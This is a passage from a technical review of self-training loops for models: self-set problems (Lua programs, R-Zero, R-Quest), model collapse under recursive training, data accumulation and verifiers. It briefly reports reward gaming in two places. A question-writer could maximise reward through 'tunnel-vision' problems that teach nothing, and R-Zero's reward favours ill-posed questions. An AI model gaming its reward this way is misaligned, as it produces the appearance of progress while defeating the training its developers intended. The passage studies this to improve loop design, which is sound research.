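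The rewriter, Llama-2-70B-chat, also brought in supervision from outside the loop, because it had trained on 1.4 million human-annotated examples by Li, Yu and colleagues' count. The answers were worse when Nguyen and colleagues used their own model, trained on the 3,200 human pairs, as the rewriter.

### Harder problems, with a program to mark them

Other loops make the model search for problems that it can't yet solve. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, had Qwen3-4B, a small language model, write short programs in Lua and predict what each would print. A Lua interpreter then ran the programs to get the true output. If any of the model's four predictions for a program was wrong, the program joined the training pool with the true output as its label.

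The first round added 300 programs to the pool, the second 600 and the third 1,200. After each round, Schröder trained a fresh copy of the original model on the whole pool, and that copy wrote the next round's programs. So only the pool carried over between rounds.

To test whether the rounds themselves helped, Schröder also trained models on programs that the original model had written and failed to predict, all collected at once. The table gives accuracy on 2,340 new programs, averaged over four runs.

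| Programs in training | Collected over successive rounds | Collected at once from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 300 | 8.7% | – |
| 900 | 13.8% | 12.4% |
| 2,100 | 16.7% | 14.6% |

Accuracy rose with the number of programs in both columns. Runs that collected them over successive rounds scored 2.1 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 4.6, but also used 57% more training steps. The experiment is therefore evidence that a growing supply of correctly labelled problems helps, but it leaves open whether an improved model has to write them. Schröder did not test whether longer training on a fixed set would do as well.

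An earlier version of the loop suggests why the supply matters. It kept training the same copy of the model, and the share of its own programs that the model failed to predict fell from 89% to 44%, which left less to learn from. Two of the four runs did not improve in the third round. The later version changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change helped. *Tool-R0* (2026), which describes a loop for teaching models to use software tools, also reports that weaker models often level off within a few rounds.

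The first round looked much better on Schröder's original exam, where correct answers rose from 12 out of 889 to between 92 and 131. That exam consisted of programs the original model had failed to predict, so the score could hardly fall. The first round added almost nothing on the new exam, where the model gained on programs it had previously got wrong but lost 37 percentage points on those it had got right.

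The interpreter can supply the right answer to a program that the model never predicts correctly. When Schröder rewarded the model for its own successful predictions instead, scores barely moved. The improvement was also limited to immediate answers. The original model could already predict at least 47% of the new exam by reasoning step by step, so the training may have taught it to give some answers immediately that it previously had to reason out. Similar loops brought no clear gain on larger programming tasks.

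### Harder problems, with the model to mark them

*Absolute Zero* (2025) also describes a model that sets its own coding tasks, which a program can check. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, do without the program and have a second copy of the model label the mathematics questions by majority vote over ten answers. If a share p of those answers agrees with the majority, the question-writer's reward is

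r = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when five of the ten answers agree and zero when all ten do. The second copy then trains on questions where three to seven answers agreed.

Huang and colleagues had two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini, check the labels in separate tests. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model:

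| Round | Average mathematics score | Correct labels, according to GPT-4o | Correct labels, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% |

In one comparison, the best R-Zero model did better at mathematics than a model trained with Absolute Zero. R-Zero has no outside checker, so a loop without one can do well for a few rounds.

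The falling label accuracy does not fully explain the decline in round 4. The larger model was still improving when 49% of its labels were correct, but a 0.6-billion-parameter model got worse after the first round, when 71% were correct. When a single model both wrote and answered the questions, its score peaked in the first round, when 63% of its labels were correct, and label accuracy fell to 33% in the third. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

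The researchers attribute the fall in label accuracy to harder questions. The model from round 1 answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's. Another possible reason is that more of the questions had no right answer.

*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, to check 200 R-Zero questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The invalid questions had missing conditions, ambiguous definitions or contradictory assumptions.

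The reward can encourage questions that have no single answer, such as "A rectangle has a perimeter of 20. What is its area?" One response might be 25, based on a square, while others might be 24 or 21. The question-writer earns a high reward for this disagreement, just as it would for a difficult but valid question.

Li, Huang and colleagues found that keeping only questions with three to seven matching answers made ill-posed questions more common, though Huang and colleagues had expected this rule to remove them. In the fifth round, only 27.6% of the questions that passed were valid. The rule still helped, since R-Zero's mathematics score was 1.7 points lower without it.

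Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether invalid questions harm training by having GPT-5.6-Sol repair the 507 invalid questions in a set of 1,273. A model trained on the repaired set scored 49.9, while one trained on the original set scored 46.5.

R-Quest first trains the model to answer "INVALID" when a question has a flaw, using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol. The question-writer then loses reward if most responses to its question are "INVALID". A frozen copy of the original model compares questions and rejects repeats. After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 51.9 and R-Zero scored 34.6, compared with 46.2 for the model they both started from. In the tenth round, the majority answer was right for 55% of R-Quest's valid questions and 2% of R-Zero's.

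The check for invalid questions mattered most for long runs. The system eventually collapsed without it, whereas removing the check for repeats caused a slower decline, and the system still performed better than the starting model. R-Quest does not call the stronger model once the loop is running, but labels from that model make up a small, fixed part of the training data in every round. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes another study that similarly concluded that such loops collapse unless designers control what enters the training set and tie the reward to something outside the model.

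### What the model never practises

A model that writes its own tasks can also narrow its training to a few kinds of problem. Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol sort R-Zero's training questions by kind of problem. The five most common kinds made up 17% of the questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth.

R-Zero's penalty for repetition did not prevent this because it compares the wording of questions. Suppose 44 of the 128 questions in a batch ask for the same calculation. If they are grouped together, each loses 44/128, or about 0.34, from a maximum reward of 1. If different wording splits them into 22 pairs, each loses only about 0.02. In the fifth round, R-Zero's method split the most common kind of question into 22 groups.

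R-Quest compares each question with eight others and rejects it if any of them poses the same kind of problem. If a share p of the batch poses the same kind of problem as a given question, that question passes with a probability of about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%. The five most common kinds made up 24% of its questions in the fifth round. Comparing each question with sixteen others made the questions even more varied, but the model scored lower. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule also removed harder versions of familiar problems, which the model needed.

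The reward can also cause narrowing. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable question-writer can maximise its reward while the other model learns nothing useful. It calls one such strategy "tunnel-vision". For instance, a question-writer could set only multiplication problems with long numbers and add digits whenever the other model's answers became too consistent, so the questions would keep getting harder without covering any other skill.

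R-Zero's selection rule also excludes problems that the model always gets wrong in the same way. If all ten answers to a question contain the same mistake, the question earns no reward and never enters the training set. Schröder's loop includes such cases because it compares the model's predictions with the interpreter's output. But this comparison can't reveal mistakes on kinds of programs that the model never writes.

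In Self-Instruct, the gap appeared within individual tasks. When GPT-3 wrote examples for a task on detecting grammatical errors, most of its sentences had no errors. Wang, Kordi and colleagues fixed this by having the model choose the label first and then write a sentence to match, which works when the possible labels are known in advance. They expected a wider gap to remain between tasks, with most of the gains on tasks common in GPT-3's original training text and little improvement on rare or unusual ones.

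A model that starts from human text writes a wider range of tasks, because it has to invent an instruction for whatever each passage contains. Li, Yu and colleagues found that their web passages added many uncommon kinds of task to the seed data. Nguyen and colleagues counted distinct three-word sequences and found that their generated instructions were more varied than Self-Instruct's, but much less varied than the requests people had typed to ChatGPT.

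## When does repeated training on generated data ruin a model?

R-Zero's questions became less varied partly because of how the system rewarded and compared them. A loop can also lose variety without any reward or selection, when each model trains on a sample of the previous model's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied this case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) because language models now write some of the web text that companies collect to train the next models. They divide model collapse into an early stage, when rare content goes missing, and a late stage, when the output barely resembles the original data and often varies far less.

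### Three sources of error

The main source of error is the finite sample. Each round uses a new sample, which may miss something the previous one included.

Limited model capacity is another source of error. Suppose the training data are the weights of mice and elephants, and the model can fit only a single bell curve. The curve will give a high probability to weights in between, although the data contain none. On its own, this error arises only in the first round, because the next model trains on data drawn from a bell curve, which it can fit exactly.

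The last source of error is the training procedure, which may not reach the best fit even with unlimited data and a large enough model.

These errors interact. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a more flexible model has less error from limited capacity, but it can also fit the noise in a small sample more closely.

### A bell curve that narrows

The effect of finite samples is easiest to calculate when the whole model is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². In each round, we draw n numbers from the current curve, fit a new curve to them, and throw the old one away. The maximum-likelihood fit, which is the curve that makes the sample most probable, has variance

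σ²_new = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the sample. This tends to come out too small, because a sample lies closer to its own average than to the true mean. The squared distances from μ have an expected sum of nσ². Measuring from x̄ instead reduces the sum by n(x̄ − μ)², which has an expected value of σ². So

E[σ²_new] = (1/n) × (nσ² − σ²) = (1 − 1/n) × σ²

After t rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^t times the original. With n = 100, about 37% remains after 100 rounds.

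Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, so the expected variance stays constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and repeating this usually shrinks the variance. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original. With n = 100, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs with growing variance keep the average at 100%. Without the correction, a typical run keeps only about 13%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs matter more than averages, because training a large language model many times is too expensive.

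The speed depends heavily on n, the count of numbers in each round. When n is a million, the expected variance of the maximum-likelihood curve takes about 700,000 rounds to halve.

### A rare item that never comes back

Rare content can disappear much sooner. Suppose a model has learned exactly how often each species appears in a collection of bird photographs, and one photograph in 1,000 shows a bittern. A sample of 1,000 generated images will contain no bitterns with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, a new model that matches the sample exactly will give bitterns a probability of zero, and so will every model after it.

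If the bittern survives the first round, it faces a similar risk in the next. For large samples, the chance that an item has disappeared depends on how many copies of it the first sample should contain on average:

| Expected copies | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |

The average share of bitterns over many runs stays the same, which agrees with the zero gradient for a model that trains on its own unaltered samples. But within a run, a species can recover from a small share unless it reaches zero. Shumailov and colleagues show that such a loop eventually produces only one item. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share.

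### Wikipedia text, round after round

To test language models, Shumailov and colleagues first trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on that output. They measured perplexity on real test articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

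When later rounds used no original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. A model with no training on these articles scored 115, so the later models kept most of what the first had learned. When every round included a random 10% of the original data, the models degraded only slightly. Those runs also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original text may not account for the whole difference.

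The generated text looked worse than the scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the model in round 9 produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the rounds, the models produced a larger share of text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but also a larger share of text that the first model would almost never have written. A penalty for repetition did not help and doubled the perplexity.

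The experiment does not isolate the effect of finite samples. The models generated the data with beam search, which pushed it towards predictable text in every round. The prompts counteracted this by keeping the output tied to real topics, since they came from the real articles each time.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

Both proofs of collapse assume that each model trains only on the previous model's output. The original paper misprinted this condition, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected it in *Author Correction*. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens if the old data stay in the training set.

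The answer can be calculated for linear regression. Suppose the true rule is y = x·w* + noise, and the first model estimates w* from T real examples with d features each. In every later round, the latest model relabels the same inputs, with fresh noise of variance σ². If the new labels replace the old ones, each round adds its own error to the errors from earlier rounds. The error after n rounds is then n × c, where c = σ²d / (T − d − 1) is the error of the first model.

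If the new labels join the old ones, the estimate after n rounds is

ŵ_n = w* + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ × (E_1 + E_2/2 + E_3/3 + … + E_n/n)

where X holds the inputs and E_i is the noise added in round i. When batch i arrives, it makes up only 1/i of the training set, so its noise moves the estimate only 1/i as far. Squaring turns this into 1/i²:

error = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < c × π²/6 ≈ 1.64c

The table compares these errors with those of an intermediate method, whose training set grows just as fast but consists entirely of the latest model's output. All figures are multiples of c.

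| Rounds | Replace | Replace, with growing data sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

More data slows the growth in the middle column, but only keeping the old data stops it.

The bound also requires the noise to be independent from round to round. If every model instead shifts its labels by the same amount b, the estimate after n rounds is off by b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). This error grows slowly, reaching 1.9b after ten rounds and 4.2b after 100, but it has no upper limit. Coherent errors cause the same problem in majority voting.

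Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar contrast in neural networks. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, starting with a new model in each round. Test error rose when they replaced the stories with generated ones, and stayed level or fell when they added the generated stories to the existing data. Error still rose, but more slowly, when they replaced the stories with a generated set as large as the accumulated one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the data that kept error from rising came from outside the training loop but not from humans.

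Results for a generator of molecule shapes were similar, but a generator of human faces still got slowly worse when its data accumulated. It kept broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses. One possible reason for the decline is a consistent error like b. When new data replaced the old data instead, the face generator ended up producing nearly the same face every time.

### When the budget is fixed

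Accumulating data takes more and more compute, because after 100 rounds the training set is 100 times its original size. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes pooling all the data so far and training on a fixed-size sample as a practical compromise.

Under a fixed training budget, the real data make up a shrinking share of each sample as the pool grows. Suppose one of 100 original photographs shows a bittern, and the models have stopped generating bitterns. Once the pool has grown to 1,000 images, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including that photograph. The models can still start generating bitterns again, which they can't under full replacement, but each new batch makes this less likely. Accumulation under a fixed budget therefore slows the loss of rare content but may not stop it.

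Shi and colleagues trained image generators on their own output and measured how far each new image was from the nearest one in the training set. The first models, trained on about 33,000 real photographs, produced new images, but after several rounds of replacing the training data with generated images, the models could only copy. The images had formed tight clusters, which are easier to memorise, although their overall spread had hardly changed. Models also began copying when generated images were added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. This form of collapse came within about 20 rounds, whereas Shi and colleagues note that shrinking variance is usually too slow to matter in practice.

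### Adding fresh human data

Engineers can also keep the training set at a fixed size and put new human data into every round. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the training data in such a loop as a mixture:

data = (1 − λ) × human data + λ × model output

In the regression example, each model then inherits a share λ of its predecessor's error and adds its own noise. The squared error settles at about c / (1 − λ²), which is 1.3c when half the data are human, 5.3c when 10% are, and 50c when 1% are. Even a small share of human data prevents unlimited growth, but the error can settle at a high level.

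A consistent error builds up much more than a random one. If each round adds a shift of b, the total settles at b / (1 − λ). With 10% human data this is 10b, so the squared error is a hundred times that from a single round. Decoding methods that favour probable text can cause this kind of error.

*FORTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested a less favourable mixture on language models with about a billion parameters. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data, and the researchers added one new batch of human text. The human share fell from 100% to 50%, then 33%, and to about 15% by the sixth stage. The models declined despite the fresh text, but collapse did not appear reliably with fewer than six stages.

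### What counts as collapse

Researchers often disagree about whether a model has collapsed because they define collapse differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one case, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment counted any increase as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, because their definition requires the error to keep growing.

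In the Wikipedia experiment, as Schaeffer and colleagues read it, perplexity rose, fell a little and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. That is a lasting loss of quality, but not the steady decline into uselessness that "collapse" suggests. The bell-curve proof also mixes two effects, a drifting mean and a shrinking variance. It shows that the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit, but this happens only because the mean drifts.

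Schaeffer and colleagues then asked which kinds of collapse are likely in large-scale training. They expect companies to keep their old data, improve its quality and add both human and generated text. The right-hand column below applies the evidence so far to that situation.

| Meaning of "collapse" | Outlook if the original data stay in training |
|---|---|
| Error on real data rises drastically | Avoidable; mostly a result of deleting old data |
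| Error rises at all, compared with real data alone | Possible; it happened to the face generator but not to the story models |
| Error grows without limit | Not with independent noise; slow growth with consistent errors |
| Variance shrinks to zero | Too slow to matter with large samples |
| Additional data bring less improvement | Disputed |
| Whole kinds of content vanish or merge | Mainly a risk when old data disappear |
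| Rare content vanishes | A realistic threat |
| Output includes things the real data never would | Seen without the original data; unclear with it |

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that forecasts of catastrophe rest on unrealistic experiments, and that the threat to rare content deserves more attention than it gets. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation paper, so the two works are not independent.

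The dispute over additional data concerns small amounts of generated text. Shabgahi and colleagues cite earlier work in which as little as 1% generated text caused collapse, and in which larger models and data sets did not reliably prevent it. But generated text can also help. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes language models trained partly on existing text that a model had rewritten. In the largest run, training on a mixture with 32% rewritten text gave better results on most benchmarks than training without any. The experiment did not train further models on the output of these models, so it does not show how such a mixture would perform over many rounds.

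### Code models that trained on their own programs

Three experiments from 2026 followed loops of this kind in more detail. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) put four code-writing models through five rounds. In each round, a model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, and the researchers trained it on 5,000 of those programs for 3,000 steps. The figures below are from runs in which nobody checked the programs, and show the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on two tests of short programs.

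| Model | HumanEval+, start | HumanEval+, round 5 | MBPP+, start | MBPP+, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) | 17.1 | 7.3 | 29.4 | 1.9 |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4 | 10.4 | 49.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2 | 4.3 | 58.2 | 8.2 |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 | 21.4 |

The model that started strongest declined the most on both tests. By round 5, only a third of the programs Qwen2.5-Coder produced for training would run.

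These losses are much larger than those in the Wikipedia experiment. One difference is that each round here continued training the previous model, so damage to the model could build up along with damage to the data.

### Language that becomes tidier, then poorer

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, separated the two kinds of damage. They ran ten rounds of training with two 7-billion-parameter language models, starting from 50,000 passages of ordinary text. Each round, they trained a fresh copy of the original model, so only the data carried over.

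Compositional structure is how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar grammar. "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The bank sent a bill to the tenant" describe the same kind of event with the same sentence pattern, and a text with many such matches scores high. For Llama 2, one of the models measured, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by round 3, then fell to 0.31 by round 10. Human text scored about 0.43. Someone who looked only at the first three rounds would have concluded that the repeated training was making the language more orderly.

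The early rise might have come only from the models cleaning up irregular text. To test this, Guo, Wu and Yiu started another loop from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. Its score still rose, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. They conclude that this rules out the clean-up explanation, but the rise was only a third as large as with ordinary text, so clean-up could still account for much of the original increase. Self-training in linear regression shows a similar rise and fall.

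Rare types of sentence lost the most variety. Of 50 types ranked by how common they were, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original entropy after ten rounds, and the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "It was Anna who called" were among the first to disappear. Verbs also became more regular. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by round 3, though "went" mostly stayed the same.

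Truncated sampling removed improbable words in every round, so chance omissions probably explain only part of the loss. Truncation also contributes to overconfidence in self-training. At lower sampling temperatures, structure peaked in round 2 instead of round 4.

### Forecasting the loss of a rare category

In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) tried to predict such losses without running the loop. They trained many models for a single round, on data sets with different numbers of rare examples, and recorded how often each model produced rare items. They combined these frequencies with the exact probabilities of drawing each number of rare examples to calculate what should happen over six rounds.

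In their image test, every training set had 128 pictures of T-shirts and bags. Some were fresh real pictures, 20% of them showing bags, and the previous model generated the rest. A run failed if, after six rounds, the model generated typical bags less than half as often as they occurred in the real data. A typical bag was one that a separate classifier recognised with high confidence. In some runs, the researchers added random noise to the generated pictures' internal codes before reusing them.

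| Fresh real pictures out of 128 | Noise added | Runs that failed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42.2% | 35.0% |
| 72 | No | 8.9% | 10.9% |
| 72 | Yes | 35.4% | 34.6% |
| 112 | Yes | 7.8% | 10.3% |

Fresh data clearly helped, but how much a loop needs depends on what else is done to the data. With added noise, the failure rate was still more than a third even when 72 of the 128 pictures were real. Bags were also not very rare in these tests. In earlier tests without noise, bags made up between 1.25% and 12.5% of the real pictures, and the failure rate exceeded 20% in 15 of 16 settings.

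The overall share of bags was a poor warning signal because it hid the loss of typical bags. In the noisy runs with 72 real pictures, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags after six rounds, but typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had turned some T-shirts into odd-looking bags and typical bags into untypical ones.

The forecasts were off by about 3 percentage points on average. In simpler tests with ten kinds of generator, the average forecast error was between 2.6 and 5.7 points for nine of them. It was 16.4 points for the tenth, because that generator's output kept drifting over several rounds in a way that didn't show up in single rounds. The method therefore works best when a model responds to its data in about the same way every round. All of these tests were far smaller than the training of a language model.

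### Why selection changes the result

In the collapse results above, the models trained on their own largely unfiltered output. This reasonably represents generated text that leaks onto the web and back into training sets, but less so the loops that engineers build on purpose. *Spend Wisely* (2025) points out that engineers typically select and verify generated data before using it in the later stages of training.

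Without selection, an item's expected share of the training data stays the same, but its actual share varies by chance, so a rare item is likely to disappear eventually. A verifier that favours correct answers raises their expected share. Suppose a correct solution appears once in the training data, and selection doubles its expected number of copies in each round while it is still rare. The chance that it ever disappears is then about 20%, whereas without selection it would almost certainly disappear. If the verifier prefers common answers, rare correct ones disappear faster.

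Filtering the generated data had mixed results in the 2026 experiments that tried it. When Guo, Wu and Yiu kept the 70% of passages that a separate, larger model scored highest, compositional structure ended at 0.48, above its starting level. Keeping a random 70% made no difference. In the code experiment, every filter that Song and colleagues tried still left the models below their starting scores. A filter can only select from what the model still produces, so once the model has stopped producing bitterns, they can return only through the original photographs or new ones.

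## What does a verifier add, and what happens if it is biased?

Although a filter can only choose among answers the model already produces, retraining on the accepted ones can still teach the model something new.

### One bit per sample

Suppose a model estimates a single quantity. Its current estimate is 2, and it generates numbers scattered around 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Training on all of them changes nothing, because their average is also 2. If a verifier accepts only numbers between −0.4 and 2.4, it rejects about 34% of them for being too high and 1% for being too low, so the accepted numbers average 1.47. The verifier gives only one bit per number, yes or no, but training on the accepted numbers moves the model towards 1, the middle of the accepted range.

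Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed this process in linear regression. The true rule is y = x·θ* + noise, and the first model estimates θ* from real examples. In each later round, the latest model generates outputs for new inputs, and the next model trains only on the pairs that the verifier accepts. The verifier has its own idea of the rule, θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge center. It accepts a pair if

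|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here r sets how strict the verifier is, ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector, and σ_c allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*. The model is never given θ_c or r.

### Less noise, more bias

One round of verification reduces the random error in the model's estimate but can add a systematic one. In the version with a single quantity, a model that averages n₀ real numbers with variance σ² has an expected squared error of σ²/n₀. After one verified round with n₁ accepted samples, the error is approximately

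σ² × [ v/n₁ + b² + (v² + b·s)/n₀ ]

The three constants describe the numbers the verifier would accept if the model's estimate were exactly right. The constant v is their variance as a share of σ², b is how far their average lies from the truth, and s measures how lopsided their distribution is.

If the accepted range is centred on the truth and extends 1.4 standard deviations each way, then b and s are zero and v is 0.5. With plenty of generated samples, the error falls to a quarter of σ²/n₀, as if the engineers had collected four times as much real data.

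A verifier with bias b adds a b² term to the error, and generating more data does not remove it. With 100 real numbers and σ = 1, the starting error is 0.010. One round with a verifier whose centre is off by 0.1 reduces the error to about 0.005, but if the centre is off by 0.2, the error rises to about 0.013. The break-even bias here is about 0.17. A model that starts out more accurate needs a less biased verifier to improve, so with 10,000 real numbers the break-even bias would be only 0.017.

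### Where repeated rounds lead

Over many rounds, the model approaches the verifier's centre. Yi and colleagues prove that, for some ρ below 1,

expected squared distance from θ_c after k rounds ≤ ρ^(2k) × starting value + sampling noise

The sampling noise vanishes if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster to the same point. Without a verifier, the corresponding factor is 1, and the model has no tendency to move in any particular direction.

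The table shows the model's distance from the truth in a simplified case. The truth is 0, the verifier's centre is 1, there is no sampling noise, and each round halves the model's distance to the centre. The range from −0.4 to 2.4 has roughly this effect on a model already close to the centre.

| Starting estimate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
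| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |

The model that starts at 3 improves and then stalls. The one that starts at −0.5 passes the truth on its way to the verifier's centre, so it improves for one round and then gets worse. The one that starts at 0.2 is already better than its verifier and gets worse immediately, much as Artetxe and colleagues' strongest translation system did under repeated back-translation. You could not detect the problem from the verifier's acceptance rate, because when it accepts samples between −0.4 and 2.4, that rate rises towards 84% in all three cases.

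If a verifier rejects values on only one side, the estimate has no value to converge to. Yi and colleagues prove that if it rejects numbers above 2.4 but never rejects low ones, the estimate eventually falls below any given level. A loop that filtered programs only by a maximum length could similarly make them shorter and shorter.

### Digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a separate network scored new images for realism, and the generator was retrained on the top-scoring 10% for each digit. Selecting within each digit kept the easiest digits from dominating the training data.

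The best verified generator reached an FID of 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Without verification, the images degraded severely. But the strongest verifier had itself trained on all 60,000 images, so the loop passed on information from real data that the generator had not trained on. With verifiers trained on less real data, quality plateaued early or declined. When the generator also started from the 60,000 images, verification prevented collapse but did not improve quality further.

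The model's probabilities fitted real test digits better for 10 to 15 rounds and then worse, as the theory predicts, even though the generated digits kept looking sharper. The verifier judged the realism of each image separately, so it rejected unusual digits more often and did not reward variety.

In a test on news summaries, a small language model trained on its own summaries over repeated rounds, with a filter that kept those sharing the most words with human-written ones. The model improved over the early rounds and then levelled off, while a version trained without the filter stayed near its starting score for all 15 rounds. The experiment shows that human supervision can enter the loop solely through the choice of which generated summaries to keep, but this filter needed a human summary of every article.

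### How many mistakes a verifier can miss

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good a verifier has to be when each label is simply right or wrong. Suppose it keeps a share φ of the correct labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. A new model trained on the accepted data succeeds if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

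At p*, correct and wrong labels are equally common in the accepted data. In the idealised setting of two classes and unlimited data, the new model is perfect below p* and always wrong above it.

| Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Highest tolerable share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 30% | 3% | 91% |

With unlimited data, a verifier can discard most of the correct labels and still do well, as long as it discards a larger share of the wrong ones. But the theorem treats wrong labels much like random noise, which Yi and colleagues consider unrealistic. Errors that follow a rule can do damage even when they are a minority, as Wilson and colleagues' flipped rewards did.

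Feng and colleagues tested verification on a small network that computes eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. Its answers were within 1% of the true values for 20.2% of matrices. When it generated 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was within 1% for 60.4% of matrices. The network's own probabilities did not reliably identify the accurate candidates, and choosing the most probable one gave an answer within 1% for 19.2% of matrices.

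A new network trained on up to 10 million of these answers without verification did worse than the network that produced them. A perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. Feng and colleagues also tested verifiers that accepted some of the wrong answers. The new network did better than the old one once the verifier accepted no more than about half of the wrong answers, even though roughly two-thirds of the accepted answers were then still wrong. The theorem would have required a stricter verifier, but an answer that just misses the 1% tolerance is still a useful approximation.

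A better model is not always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries, then had Llama-2 and Llama-3 each select among them. Llama-3 wrote better summaries itself, but its selections worked no better than random ones. Training on Llama-2's selections produced a model that beat the original. Estimates of p* for the two selectors predicted this result, so engineers with some trusted answers can compare verifiers before training. Llama-2's success does not show that a model can improve without outside input, because the loop also gave it many news articles it had not trained on.

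### Too strict, too predictable

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, found that a strict verifier is not always ideal, even if it is unbiased. They studied linear regression with a verifier that knows the true rule and accepts any output within a tolerance δ of the correct value. The model adds random noise to its outputs, much as a language model does when it samples at a higher temperature.

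A moderate amount of noise reduced the final error. Suppose a model's answers for some input are all about 2 too high because there is almost no noise. A strict verifier rejects them all. It accepts answers mainly on inputs where the model was already right, so the next model learns little. With more noise, some answers land near the correct value by luck, and the verifier accepts those. When the noise is large enough, the error inherited from the old model shrinks roughly in proportion to (δ/σ̃)⁴, where σ̃ is the size of the noise, but too much noise raises the final error again.

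Tightening the tolerance can also increase the error when engineers retrain only some of the model's parameters, a common way to save computing power. The frozen parameters keep their errors, which act as extra noise in the accepted data, and a stricter verifier leaves fewer samples to average that noise out. In simulations, the error first fell and then rose as the tolerance tightened. When all parameters were retrained over repeated rounds, a strict enough verifier cut the influence of the starting error by a constant factor each round. The verifier was centred on the true rule in this case, so the model approached that rule.

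### When the verifier has a favourite

A verifier can also pick the best of several outputs. Midjourney, an image service, offers four versions of each picture, and users choose one to enlarge. Some of the chosen pictures have ended up in public data sets.

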